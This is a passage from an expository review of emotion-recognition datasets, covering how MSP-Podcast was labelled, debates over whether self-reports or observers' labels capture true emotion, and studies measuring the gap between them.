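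### How researchers built MSP-Podcast

The speech dataset MSP-Podcast is an example of observer labelling at scale. Version 1.11 had 151,654 segments from 2,172 speakers (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026, *What You Feel Is Not What They See*). The final version, 2.0, has 267,905 segments from 3,641 known speakers. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes the ten years of work behind it.

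The team collected 6,007 podcasts, almost all under licences that allow sharing, and used software to cut them into single-speaker turns. They kept turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because a rater needs some context but an emotion can change during a long turn. They discarded noisy clips and clips with music.

That left millions of turns, most of them probably neutral. The team ran several emotion-recognition models on them and sent the turns with the strongest predicted emotions to raters. This makes the dataset richer in emotion, but it favours emotions that existing models can detect. Because of this concern, Busso and colleagues built one test set without this step. In that set, 46% of clips were labelled neutral, compared with about 30% of the whole dataset, and kappa for the main emotion was 0.29, against 0.41 overall. The raters' agreement therefore depends partly on which clips they were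 given.

The team first recruited crowd workers as raters and checked them by mixing in clips it had already labelled. Around September 2021, it began to suspect bots, because workers were taking new tasks the moment they appeared and some had labelled every clip in a batch "happy". The team eventually deleted 44,968 ratings from 430 workers and switched to students at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had to pass a screening test.

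Each student received a weekly report comparing their agreement with that of the others. Those who fell below a threshold had to relabel clips on which they had differed from a consistent group, and then saw the group's answers. This reduces careless labeling, but it also discourages unusual perceptions, since correctly hearing sadness under a cheerful voice would have lowered a student's agreement score. Because 75 students supplied 66% of the ratings, the perceptions recorded in MSP-Podcast are largely those of students at one university.

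At least five raters heard each clip. They scored valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7, then chose one main emotion from a list of eight or wrote in another. Finally, they ticked every emotion they noticed on a list of 16.

The team averaged the numerical ratings and labeled each clip with the main emotion that got the most votes. A clip with two votes for anger and one each for sadness, contempt and neutral is labeled "anger", while a clip with two for anger, two for sadness and one for neutral is labeled "no agreement". The first clip looks more settled, although the same number of people heard anger in both. *The Influence of Annotation, Corpus Design, and Evaluation on the Outcome* (2016) describes other projects that weight each rater by how closely they agree with the rest, which also treats agreement as a sign of quality.

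In version 2.0 of MSP-Podcast, 48,180 clips (18%) have no winning emotion. The share was 25% in IEMOCAP, according to *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022). The MSP-Podcast team kept these clips in the release but left them out of the hidden test set that it uses to rank other groups' models. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how the models handle speech that listeners can't agree on, which a company using one on real phone calls will also encounter.

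Researchers can still use clips whose listeners disagree about the emotion. *MEDUSA* (2025) describes a system that learned from the full spread of votes, which let it use about 20,000 clips without a consensus. Giordano and colleagues found that training on the full spread instead of the winning label alone barely changed which emotion their models ranked first, but brought the models' probabilities much closer to the listeners' votes. If the target is perceived emotion, the label should include the disagreement, because it shows how people perceive the clip.

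### When perceived emotion is sold as feeling

The main objection is that people who use observers' labels may treat them as records of what the speaker felt. For example, a dataset builder might record that most of five students thought a voice sounded angry. A company could then train a model on the data and sell it as software that detects anger, and a customer could use it to decide which callers or employees are angry. Mohammad observes that scientific papers commonly describe the task as inferring what a speaker feels, and that this is perhaps the description most often misused. He adds that users often have one emotion task in mind and wrongly assume that an off-the-shelf system was designed for it. The difference matters in practice because the models that El-Tawil and colleagues trained on MSP-Podcast predicted other listeners' ratings much better than speakers' own reports of how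 calm or excited they were.

Defenders reply that this is misuse, and that the labels are accurate for their stated purpose. A poll that asks who people expect to win an election can measure their expectations accurately even if those expectations turn out to be wrong, and the pollster is not to blame if a newspaper prints it as the result. Muhammad and colleagues were careful to define their target, disclaim any knowledge of true feelings, and forbid commercial use and high-risk use by state actors without their approval.

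The reply is fair to them, but many datasets are made without such care. Štajner (2021), in *Exploring Reliability of Gold Labels for Emotion Detection in Twitter*, tabulated 13 earlier projects that had labelled emotions in text. Raters judged the emotion of the writer or speaker in five, of the text itself in four and of the reader in one, and the other three papers did not specify. The writer's emotion can differ from the reader's. Her example is the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final", which was probably neutral for the journalist but not for Italian or French readers. Busso and colleagues present podcasts as a source of "authentic emotional data", meaning that the speakers were not acting from a script. But nobody asked the speakers what they felt, and a podcast host may well be performing.

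The definition of perceived emotion also makes it easy to confuse with felt emotion. Raters who judge what a speaker "might have felt" are guessing at a feeling, and they can be wrong about it even if the dataset sets out to collect only such guesses. These errors do no harm in a caption, but buyers of software that decides whether a job candidate is enthusiastic, or whether a driver is too angry to be safe, need to know the actual feeling, and a clearer disclaimer would not provide it. The seller would need self-reports for at least some of the same recordings to find out how often the guesses are right.

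## The case that neither kind of label is the truth

If speakers' own reports are correct, comparing listeners' guesses with them shows how often the guesses are right. If not, the comparison shows only how often two fallible sources agree. Some researchers think no label can be the whole truth because an emotion has several parts. Others, following the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, doubt that there is a finished emotion for a label to match. A group of computer scientists would rather keep the disagreement between labels than settle it. A statistician might say only that the feeling is real but nobody observes it directly.

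### One emotion, several components

Most emotion theorists agree that an emotional response includes at least what the person experiences, what their body does, and what their face and behaviour show. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* pairs experience with self-report, bodily change with sensors, and expression with analysis of facial movement. Theories such as Scherer's component process model add appraisal, the person's evaluation of the situation.

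A student waiting outside an oral exam judges that the exam matters and that she may fail it. Her pulse is fast and she feels dread, but she keeps her face still because her classmates are watching. She would write "dread", a passer-by would write "calm", and a wristband would record a high heart rate. Each is correct about one component, but none is correct about the emotion if "emotion" means all the components together.

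It matters which component of emotion a dataset records because the components don't always change together. *Multimodal prediction of trait emotional intelligence* cites studies in which self-reports and physiological measures did not correlate, and suggests that people may answer in socially desirable ways, regulate their emotions or lack awareness of them. These explanations affect labels differently, because someone who gives a socially desirable answer misreports the experience, while someone who hides dread behind a still face may report it accurately.

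The component view also fits observer labels less well than it seems to, because raters seldom describe only the expression. BRIGHTER's raters, for example, were openly guessing at the experience. And someone can accept every component and still treat the grieving widower's self-report as the truth if they think, as many people do in his case, that the experience matters most.

### Constructed emotion

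Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is a deeper challenge, because it implies that there is no emotion to report until the brain has categorised what is happening. Barrett and Lida argue in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that the brain receives signals from the body and the world but has no direct access to their causes. A pounding heart could come from a threat, a flight of stairs or a cup of coffee. The brain therefore uses similar past events to predict what the signals mean and what to do about them, and incoming signals confirm or correct the prediction. If those past events were instances of fear, the pounding heart takes on the meaning of fear, and the whole episode becomes an instance of fear. Categorising is part of what makes the episode an emotion, and it happens automatically, whether or not anyone asks for a label.

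Barrett and Lida hold that no facial movement, pulse or pattern of neural firing has a built-in emotional meaning. They compare these signals to a dandelion, which is food in a salad, a weed in a garden and a flower in a bouquet. Studying the plant more closely would not reveal which it really is. People scowl, cry, freeze or laugh in anger, and some smile to intimidate.

Numeric ratings have the same problem. In an earlier version of the theory, people had feelings of valence and arousal and turned them into emotions by categorising them. Barrett and Lida now describe valence and arousal as features that the brain computes while making meaning. On this view, a dataset that replaces "afraid" with a valence rating of 2 is not recording anything more basic than the word.

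In *Agreement vs. accuracy*, Barrett imagines two friends who watch a man stamp his foot. One sees anger and the other dejection. The friends can check whether they agree with each other, with the man, or with the norms of their culture, but without a physical "fingerprint" for each emotion, "accuracy can never be computed". The man and his observers also categorise different information, since only he can feel his own body. In *Emotion Perception as Conceptual Synchrony*, Gendron and Barrett (2018) propose that researchers study how closely two people's interpretations align instead of scoring one against the other.

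This view still favours self-reports over observers' labels. Barrett and Lida call instances of emotion "first-person phenomena", which exist only in relation to somebody who categorises them, but they reject the idea that anything goes. There is still a fact about how the man's own brain made sense of the moment, and his report is better evidence of it than a stranger's. Andreotta holds that Barrett mistook flu for attraction on her coffee date. On her theory, the attraction was presumably real while it lasted, and the flu only explains where the flutter came from. But a person who picks from a list of 27 words a month later is categorising afresh, in a different bodily state and situation. The theory therefore supports momentary reports more than recalled ones, although it treats neither as a reading of an emotion that existed before it was categorised.

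Gendron and Barrett also write that observers' inferences vary in how well they approximate another person's state. This claim is hard to reconcile with a ban on talk of accuracy, unless the state exists and researchers have no independent way to check it.

Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, tested whether software would find emotion categories in data without being given the labels. In one of their three datasets, 16 people had their brains scanned while they immersed themselves in scenarios written to induce happiness, sadness or fear. A program trained on those labels identified the right one 46% of the time, against 33% by chance. Software that grouped similar scans without the labels produced groups that did not match the categories. The groups also failed to match in the other two datasets, which held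 bodily signals from 46 people in daily life and ratings of film clips from 853 viewers. These results fit Barrett's view but do not establish it. The team, which included Barrett, called the work a proof of concept and acknowledged that current scanners may be too insensitive to find such categories.

Critics think something does precede the categorising. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines an emotion as a state that a reward or punisher produces and that gives an animal goals to act on. A rat could be in such a state without any concept of fear, and a person could be in it before finding a word for it. If Rolls is right, a label can be wrong about that state. The evidence so far does not settle the matter. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* notes that scientists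 understand too little about how brain computations produce psychological phenomena to examine directly how a brain constructs an emotion.

Van Heijst and colleagues suggested that the older theory of basic emotions explains bodily states, while Barrett's theory explains the feelings that arise from them. This split would suit dataset builders, because sensors could supply the truth about the state and self-reports the truth about the feeling. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025), Barrett and colleagues reject the split and call the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable".

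### Keeping the disagreement

Computer scientists came to distrust single answers for more practical reasons. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowds of workers how two highlighted medical terms in a sentence were related. Every worker marked "treats" for a sentence naming antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. For a sentence about people using DDT on disease-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, the answers were a mix of "treats" and "prevents". Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it shows which sentences are vague. They recorded the number of votes for every possible answer instead of choosing a winner. The overall pattern of votes stopped changing much at about 15 workers per sentence, three times the minimum per clip in MSP-Podcast.

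Their medical experts made a mistake that should worry supporters of self-report. One sentence mentioned a physician who had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as expressing a cause because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while lay workers read the sentence more literally. A woman labelling her own post could make the same mistake. She knows that she was grieving when she wrote it, so she may find grief in words that do not convey it, and her label could then describe her feelings accurately but not the text.

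Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* because "disagreement" implies that two labels cannot both be right. Plank distinguishes this variation from errors, such as lapses of attention, and urges researchers to release every rater's labels with background information about the raters. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) call the general approach data perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. In its weak form, researchers gather many opinions but still reduce them to one label, as the BRIGHTER team did. In its strong form, they keep all the opinions through training and testing.

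Perspectivists can accept that a truth exists. Basile and colleagues also apply perspectivism to medicine, and cite kappas of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply, in brain-wave recordings. The students who labelled emotions in IEMOCAP reached 0.27. But a patient either has ischaemia or doesn't, however little the doctors agree, so low agreement on emotion labels doesn't rule out a fact about what the speaker felt. Aroyo and Welty go much further and hold that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but their experiments don't require that conclusion.

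A harder problem for emotion data is that perspectivists usually count raters as equals. Suppose the widower labels his evening "grief" and eleven dinner guests label it "happy". The distribution would be 92% "happy" and 8% "grief", which treats the only person who felt his emotions as one-twelfth of the evidence. Researchers can fix this by recording which label came from him, as Plank's advice about background information would suggest. They also need some way to tell a perspective from a mistake, such as the labels from suspected bots that called every MSP-Podcast clip in a batch "happy". Plank describes this problem as largely overlooked.

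### Two imperfect measures of an unseen state

The statistical position is less radical. It assumes that there is a true value, say of how aroused a person was during a clip, which no instrument reads directly. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable. Here T stands for the true value, S for the self-report and O for the observers' average rating. The validity of a measure, v, is its correlation with T. If the errors in S and O are unrelated, the two measures go together only because both reflect T, and

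r<sub>SO</sub> = v<sub>S</sub> × v<sub>O</sub>

Suppose the correlation between self-reports and observer labels is 0.35. Validities of 0.7 for self-report and 0.5 for observers would produce it, or the other way around. Perfect self-reports and observers with a validity of 0.35 would also fit, as would the reverse. Collecting more clips doesn't help, because the correlation still gives only one equation for the two unknown validities. Anyone who reads the 0.35 as the observers' accuracy has assumed that self-reports are perfect.

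Nutrition researchers have the same trouble with questionnaires about what people eat, and many of them use the method of triads, which adds another measure. For emotion this could be a physiological signal such as skin conductance, P. There are now three equations:

r<sub>SO</sub> = v<sub>S</sub>v<sub>O</sub>, r<sub>SP</sub> = v<sub>S</sub>v<sub>P</sub>, r<sub>OP</sub> = v<sub>O</sub>v<sub>P</sub>

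Multiplying the two that contain S and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels everything except v<sub>S</sub> squared, so

v<sub>S</sub> = √(r<sub>SO</sub> × r<sub>SP</sub> / r<sub>OP</sub>)

and, in the same way, v<sub>O</sub> = √(r<sub>SO</sub> × r<sub>OP</sub> / r<sub>SP</sub>). Take some invented but plausible values: 0.35 between self-report and observers, 0.20 between self-report and skin conductance, and 0.15 between observers and skin conductance. The validity of self-report is then √(0.35 × 0.20 / 0.15), or about 0.68, and that of observers is about 0.51. Skin conductance itself scores only 0.29.

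The answer assumes that each measure has a linear relation to the true value and that the measures' random errors are independent. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* states both assumptions. The table shows how the example changes if some of a correlation comes from shared errors instead of from T.

| Assumption | Self-report validity | Observer validity |
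|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Self-report and observers share errors worth 0.15 of their 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Self-report and skin conductance share errors worth 0.10 of their 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Observers and skin conductance share errors worth 0.05 of their 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Self-report and observers might share errors because both follow the same script, such as the expectation that people at funerals are sad. That lowers both validities but doesn't change which is higher. Errors shared with skin conductance matter more because they can change that order. If someone sweating from the heat concludes that they are agitated, their report contains the same error as the sensor, and in the example a modest amount of this error gives observer labels the higher validity.

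Dividing one formula by the other gives v<sub>S</sub>/v<sub>O</sub> = r<sub>SP</sub>/r<sub>OP</sub>, so which label is closer to the truth depends entirely on the correlations with the added measure. Here those are the two smallest numbers and the hardest to estimate. With 100 clips, a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.34. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.15 and 0.20 would require about 3,900 independent clips.

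### Why physiology is a weak tiebreaker

Nutrition researchers can often do better by using biomarkers, such as nutrients in blood or urine. *Use of the Method of Triads* explains that biomarkers are a good choice because their random errors are independent of the errors in dietary questionnaires. A blood test doesn't depend on a person's memory of what they ate. In *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire*, the three correlations for folate were 0.48, 0.45 and 0.49, which gave validities between 0.66 and 0.72.

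Even there, the method can produce impossible or imprecise estimates. *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* reports a validity of 1.10 for vitamin B12, which the researchers reset to 1 because a correlation cannot be higher. For folate, the estimate was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.00.

Emotion researchers have no physiological measure as good as a blood test for folate. The heart races during terror, delight and stair climbing, so heart rate cannot be linearly related to valence, though its relation to arousal may be roughly linear. Azari and colleagues note that a frightened person may run or freeze, with different effects on the heart, and that the bodily patterns reported for one emotion vary between studies even when the methods are the same.

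Physiology isn't an independent check on self-report either, because asking people to report their feelings can change their physiology. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, gave people a difficult maths task designed to make them angry or ashamed. Half of the participants reported their feelings during the task, and the rest filled in a control questionnaire. In the anger condition, those who reported their feelings had a qualitatively different cardiovascular response from those who didn't. There was no significant difference in the shame condition.

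The added measure also helps define T, since the method estimates only what the three measures have in common. Suppose a researcher replaces skin conductance with a friend's rating of the same clips, and the friend correlates 0.35 with the self-report and 0.60 with the observers. The validity of self-report falls to 0.45 and that of observers rises to 0.77, although nobody has become better at reading feelings. The estimates change because the friend and the observers saw the same face, and the method counts their shared impression as part of the truth.

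Component theorists have a more basic objection. *All Happy Emotions Are Alike but Every Unhappy Emotion Is Unhappy* explains that a latent-variable model treats signs such as tension as passive indicators of an underlying anxiety, so making someone tenser should not affect the anxiety. In Scherer's component process model, the components affect one another, so tension can make a person more anxious. Barrett holds that T cannot stand for a state independent of the person's own categorising, because no such state exists. The method of triads is therefore useful only if we assume there is one state to measure.

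### Models still need something to score against

All these positions face a practical objection. Developers need a set of answers to train and score a model, so even someone who thinks that neither kind of label is the truth has to treat some set of labels as correct. Basile and colleagues concede that evaluation becomes more complex without a single ground truth, and that collecting many labels costs more.

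One reply is to score models against the whole distribution of labels. Suppose three raters hear anger in a clip and two hear sadness. One model gives anger a probability of 60% and sadness 40%, while another gives anger 99% and sadness 1%. Both models get the same accuracy, because both rank anger first. Cross-entropy, a penalty for putting low probability on answers that people gave, is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second. Plank recommends such measures, but found that most papers proposing ways to learn from varied labels still scored their models against single ones. The distribution is also a chosen target, since somebody has to decide whose opinions go into it, and on a clip with five raters it is only a rough estimate, as Inoshita stresses.

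Another reply is to keep several labels for each item and report a score for each. Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) suspect that emotions may have no ground truth, and for *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* they collected labels from the speaker, the speaker's debate partner and outside observers. A model might predict the observers' labels well and the speaker's badly, which a single score would hide. The drawback is that two models may each score better on a different label, and a developer has to decide which result matters for the product.

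The remaining reply is to state what the model should predict and stop calling it the truth. The target could be the label most listeners would give, or the word the speaker would choose within a minute. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts either one without first settling what an emotion is. They would disagree only about what a high score means. If a model predicted the speaker's word nine times in ten, a component theorist would say that it tracks reported experience, Barrett would say that it agrees with how the speaker categorised the moment, and a statistician would say that it predicts an indicator of unknown validity.

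## How much self-reports and observers' labels disagree

Several teams have collected both self-reports and observers' labels for the same recordings or texts. They nearly always find a gap, but in some studies it is barely detectable and in others observers hardly ever name the emotion that the person reported. The gap varies partly because of what researchers asked people to report, since few of these studies asked about felt emotion alone, and partly because of what the observers could see.

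### Words and numbers in acted speech

Busso and Narayanan compared self-reports with observers' labels in IEMOCAP. Six of the ten actors watched their own improvised scenes and labelled their emotion in each turn, using the same software and lists as the outside listeners. The actors knew which emotions each scene was meant to elicit. In one scene described by Busso and colleagues, a clerk turns away an applicant who has queued for an hour with the wrong ID, and the scenario calls for frustration from the applicant and anger from the clerk. An actor's label could therefore describe what they felt, what they knew the scene required, or what they meant to show. Busso and Narayanan interpret it as what the actor meant to show.

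An early comparison treated the listeners' majority vote as correct and found that individual listeners matched it 79% of the time and actors 60%. The comparison favored the listeners, because their own labels counted toward the vote. Actors also varied widely in how often they matched it. One actress did so on 79% of her turns, slightly more often than the listeners did (76%), while another did so on only 44%.

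Busso and Narayanan's better test added one rater at a time and measured how much each new label changed the entropy of the votes. Entropy is 0 when all raters give the same label and rises as the labels spread out. If two raters choose happiness, one excitement and one surprise, the entropy is 1.5 bits. A fifth vote for happiness lowers it to 1.37, and a fifth vote for sadness raises it to 1.92. On average, adding a listener's label raised the entropy by 0.11 and adding an actor's raised it by 0.22, a statistically significant difference.

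The gap looks smaller when measured by kappa. Adding an actor's labels to the listeners' lowered kappa for all six actors, from 0.34 to 0.32 on average. Since three listeners judged each turn, this implies a kappa of roughly 0.30 between an actor and a listener, against 0.34 between two listeners. Even the listeners agreed little with one another. Actors also found the list of emotions less adequate, choosing "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for listeners, and typing in words such as "irritation" and "shocked".

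Actors and listeners agreed more closely when they gave numerical ratings. Two listeners and the actor rated each turn for valence, activation and dominance, and Busso and Narayanan compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two.

| | Actor against two listeners | Listener against the actor and the other listener |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (correlation) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Activation (correlation) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
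| Dominance (correlation) | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Distance over all three scales | 1.30 | 1.34 |

The difference in distance was not significant (p = 0.115). But Busso and Narayanan had first rescaled the ratings to remove differences in level and spread between raters, so an actor who rated every turn a point higher than the listeners would still have counted as agreeing. In the raw ratings, actors used the ends of the scale more often than listeners did, giving 20.4% of turns the lowest or highest possible valence, compared with 12.5% for listeners.

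Busso and Narayanan suggest that actors and listeners can rate a turn's valence and activation similarly but label its emotion differently because actors require more intensity before they use a word such as "angry". The turns that actors called angry had more extreme valence and activation, by the actors' own ratings, than the turns that listeners called angry had by the listeners' ratings.

The pattern could also arise if everyone had the same threshold for choosing an emotion word. Each actor chose both the word and the numerical ratings for a turn, whereas the listeners who chose the words were not the ones who gave the ratings. One person's word and ratings will usually fit each other better than two people's, which would make the actors' categories look more extreme. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

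### When the numbers disagree too

Ratings of valence and arousal do not always agree so well. *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech* (Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2009) used recordings of 28 people playing the shooting game *Unreal Tournament* in teams of two friends. The researchers provoked reactions with sudden in-game deaths, surprise monsters and interference with the mouse and keyboard.

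After each session, the players watched a video of their own face alongside the recorded game. Every ten seconds they rated the arousal and valence they had felt, each from −1 to 1. They couldn't pause or rewind. These self-labels do describe felt emotion, but as the players recalled it. Six observers then rated 2,400 short clips of the players' speech, three observers to a clip.

The correlation between the players' ratings and the observers' average was 0.33 for arousal and 0.41 for valence. The two sets of ratings therefore shared about 11% of their variance for arousal and 17% for valence. The observers also placed most clips near neutral, while the players' ratings spread over the whole scale. Part of this difference comes from averaging three people's ratings, which pulls extremes towards the middle.

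Unlike the players, the observers could replay a clip, but they saw only the player's face and heard the voice, without the game. An observer who heard a shout could not tell whether a monster had just appeared or the player had just killed one. The clips lasted 1.9 seconds on average, whereas the players rated moments ten seconds apart, and the researchers matched each rating to speech that began within three seconds of it. Some of the disagreement may come from that matching, and some from noise in either set of ratings.

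The choice of clips may instead have raised the agreement. Truong and colleagues picked clips to cover the range of the players' own ratings evenly, so intense moments were probably more common in the clips than in ordinary play. A wider range of feelings usually raises a correlation, so agreement across a whole gaming session might be even lower.

Truong and colleagues also trained two versions of a program to predict ratings from the sound of the voice, one on the players' ratings and one on the observers'. Predicted and actual arousal ratings correlated 0.55 for the observers and 0.25 for the players. For valence, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.18. The researchers point out that the observer version had an unfair advantage, because the same six observers supplied ratings for both training and testing. Each player rated only themselves, so the player version always had to predict the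 ratings of someone whose rating habits it had not been trained on.

The most obvious reason agreement was so much higher in IEMOCAP is that its actors were trying to make their emotions visible to an audience, unlike players trying to survive a gunfight. The actors also rated whole turns of dialogue, in order, from the same recordings as the listeners.

### Does it help to have been there?

If observers mainly lack context, someone in the conversation should judge the speaker's emotions better than a stranger watching a video. Park and colleagues could check this with their K-EmoCon dataset. They recorded 32 students debating in pairs for about ten minutes whether South Korea should accept Yemeni refugees who had arrived on Jeju Island. After a 15-minute break, each student watched a video of their own face and rated their emotions every five seconds, then did the same for their opponent.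 Five outsiders rated the same videos.

Park and colleagues told the students to report what they had felt, not what they could see on their own faces. They acknowledge that watching video of yourself from the front may still make you judge yourself as an observer would. They had also recorded the debates from cameras on the students' heads, but decided that this footage left out too much, such as where the student was looking. If the front-view videos did push students towards an observer's view, self-reports and outside ratings should have agreed more than they otherwise would.

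Park and colleagues found that students in a debate and the people observing them generally agreed poorly about the students' emotions, even after adjusting for raters' different baselines. They subtracted each rater's most common score before calculating Krippendorff's alpha, so that it would measure whether two people noticed the same changes. Suppose a student rates her cheerfulness 1 in the first half of the debate and 2 in the second, while her opponent rates it 3 and then 4. Both think she cheered up, but alpha would be close to zero without the subtraction. Most ratings were near neutral, which left few changes to notice, and students in a formal debate may well have hidden what they felt.

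The opponents' ratings matched the students' own no better than the strangers' did. For arousal, the strangers' ratings were closer to the student's own for 22 of the 32 students, and alpha was higher by 0.145 on average. This is weak evidence against the value of context, because Park and colleagues compared one opponent with the majority vote of five strangers, and a vote removes some individual error. The opponent had also spent the debate preparing replies, which must have left little attention for the other student's mood. Park and colleagues say the difference needs further study.

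Observers who share the person's background have another kind of context. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 authors in the United States. The authors uploaded screenshots of posts from the past year and, for each one, ticked every emotion they believed it *expressed*, from the 27 categories of GoEmotions plus neutral, so an author who wrote a cheerful post on a miserable day should have ticked "joy". Six other people labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

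Li and colleagues compared the observers' labels with the authors' own using macro F1, which averages the F1 for each emotion so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. Observers of the author's own age, gender and race scored 0.32, and dissimilar observers scored 0.28. Scoring each observer separately instead of taking votes gave averages of 0.30 and 0.28. The difference is statistically significant, but even the similar observers missed most of the emotions the authors had ticked.

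Disagreement looks greater in the scores for individual posts. The median F1 was 0.29 for similar observers and zero for dissimilar ones, so for at least half of the posts the dissimilar observers' vote contained none of the author's emotions. The voting rule probably contributes to this, because an emotion needed a majority of the group. Three people choosing among 27 emotions can easily pick three different ones, which leaves the post with no emotion label.

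In many of the misses, the post gave readers little evidence of what its author felt. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and ticked love, excitement and optimism. A reader might infer love or excitement from the smiley, but optimism is hard to infer. Many of the worst cases were Reddit replies, which were shown without the conversations they belonged to. Observers did best when authors used words like "happy" or "thank you".

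Two of the researchers reviewed all 729 posts, with a third settling disagreements, and found that 9.2% of the writers' labels had no reasonable basis in the post. These writers may have clicked carelessly or reported what they felt instead of what they wrote, much as Aroyo and Welty's medical experts marked what they knew. Li and colleagues kept the labels because nobody else could verify them.

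### Observers agree with one another more than with the person

Several studies of writing, including one of social media posts by Bagdon and colleagues, have found that observers agree with each other more than with the writer. This makes low agreement more troubling than it would be if everyone disagreed equally.

The widest gap is in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, a study of customer service chats, where alpha was 0.21 between customers and annotators and 0.61 among the annotators. The 179 customers were volunteers in Belgium, mostly in their early twenties, who each role-played an invented situation, such as a problem with an airline or a phone company. They chatted in Dutch with what the researchers said was a chatbot. Student employees actually typed the replies, under instructions to steer each customer towards a positive, neutral or negative mood.

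Each customer had 12 of these conversations, each about a different invented problem, over about an hour and a half before labeling their own messages in the first one. Those labels are therefore recalled reports by somebody who was partly acting. The customers had no training in the categories, but the three annotators knew them well, since one was the study's main author and the other two were trained students who had earlier typed replies as the "chatbot". The annotators' alpha of 0.61 may therefore reflect shared training and inside knowledge as well as clear emotions in the text.

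Observers can agree with each other and still disagree with the customer. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on gratitude, with a kappa of 0.96. Yet of the messages that a customer or an annotator marked as grateful, both marked only 28%, and the annotator alone marked 56%. The annotators were probably reacting to phrases such as "thank you", which people also type out of politeness. Of the messages that either marked as "desire", the annotator alone marked 91%. A customer who writes "I want a refund" is unlikely to think of that as an emotion.

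By contrast, annotators tended to miss feelings that people rarely put into words. In more than 70% of cases where either side marked relief, fear or admiration, only the customer did. Annotators often labelled customers' relief as gratitude, perhaps because relieved people tend to write "great, thanks" rather than say they are relieved. Relief was also among the hardest emotions for Li and colleagues' observers to match.

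Part of the disagreement in the chats comes from different understandings of the labels. Trained annotators who apply a definition of "desire" and untrained customers who use its everyday meaning could agree about the customer's state of mind and still choose different labels. The researchers did not measure how much of the disagreement this explains.

Descriptions of events show the same pattern. In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023) asked people to describe an event that had caused them to feel a particular emotion. The resulting dataset, crowd-enVENT, is based on the idea that writers can communicate an emotion just by mentioning an event, as when someone writes that their dog died without adding that they were sad.

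Each writer's label describes the feeling that prompted the text, as the writer remembered it. According to *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), which reuses the data, the writers produced 6,600 descriptions, and five readers each labelled 1,200 of them. Writers and readers chose from the same 12 emotions plus "no emotion", and rated 21 appraisals (the person's evaluations of the event) from 1 to 5. On the appraisals, the readers agreed more with one another than with the writers. The descriptions were only about 20 words long, and a reader who learns from one that a colleague was promoted can't tell whether the writer had wanted the job.

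Buechel and Hahn's *EmoBank* (2017) contains no self-reports, so it is not evidence for this pattern, though people cite it as such. Its sentences come from existing text collections, and its "writer" ratings are outsiders' guesses at what the writer felt. The raters agreed more about how a sentence would affect a reader than about how its writer felt.

### Broader categories shrink the gap

Some of the disagreement should disappear when researchers merge similar emotions, because choosing between "joy" and "excitement" is partly a matter of taste. Vent, a social network whose users tag each post with their current feeling, is a good place to test this because it has so many tags. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021) paid five readers per post to guess the writer's tag on 2,640 posts, 30 for each of 88 emotions. The readers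 saw only the text, which was at most about 30 words long.

Readers picked the exact emotion 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for a random guess. When Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues grouped the emotions into nine categories, the readers were right 34% of the time, compared with 11% for a random guess, and F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.38. The readers also often disagreed with one another. On average, fewer than two of the five chose the most popular emotion for a post, and about three chose the most popular category.

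At least one of the five readers chose the writer's category for 72.5% of the posts. But the five readers also chose nearly three different categories per post, so a researcher who has only their answers would not know which one to trust. Adding readers makes a match more likely but does not solve this problem.

Li and colleagues found a similar improvement after merging their 28 categories into seven. Macro F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.47 for observers who resembled the author and from 0.28 to 0.45 for those who did not. So a good part of the original disagreement was between similar emotions, but a large part remained because observers still picked emotions from a different group or found emotion where the author had ticked "neutral".

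Longer texts may help as well. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people in the United States and Britain to recall a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally. A GPT-4o chatbot asked guided questions and assembled each person's answers into a story, mostly in their own words, which they then corrected. The stories were about 95 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), several times the length of crowd-enVENT's descriptions. Participants rated how positive and how negative the event had made them feel, and ticked as many emotions as they liked. They reported these feelings from memory, after answering questions about why the event had affected them.

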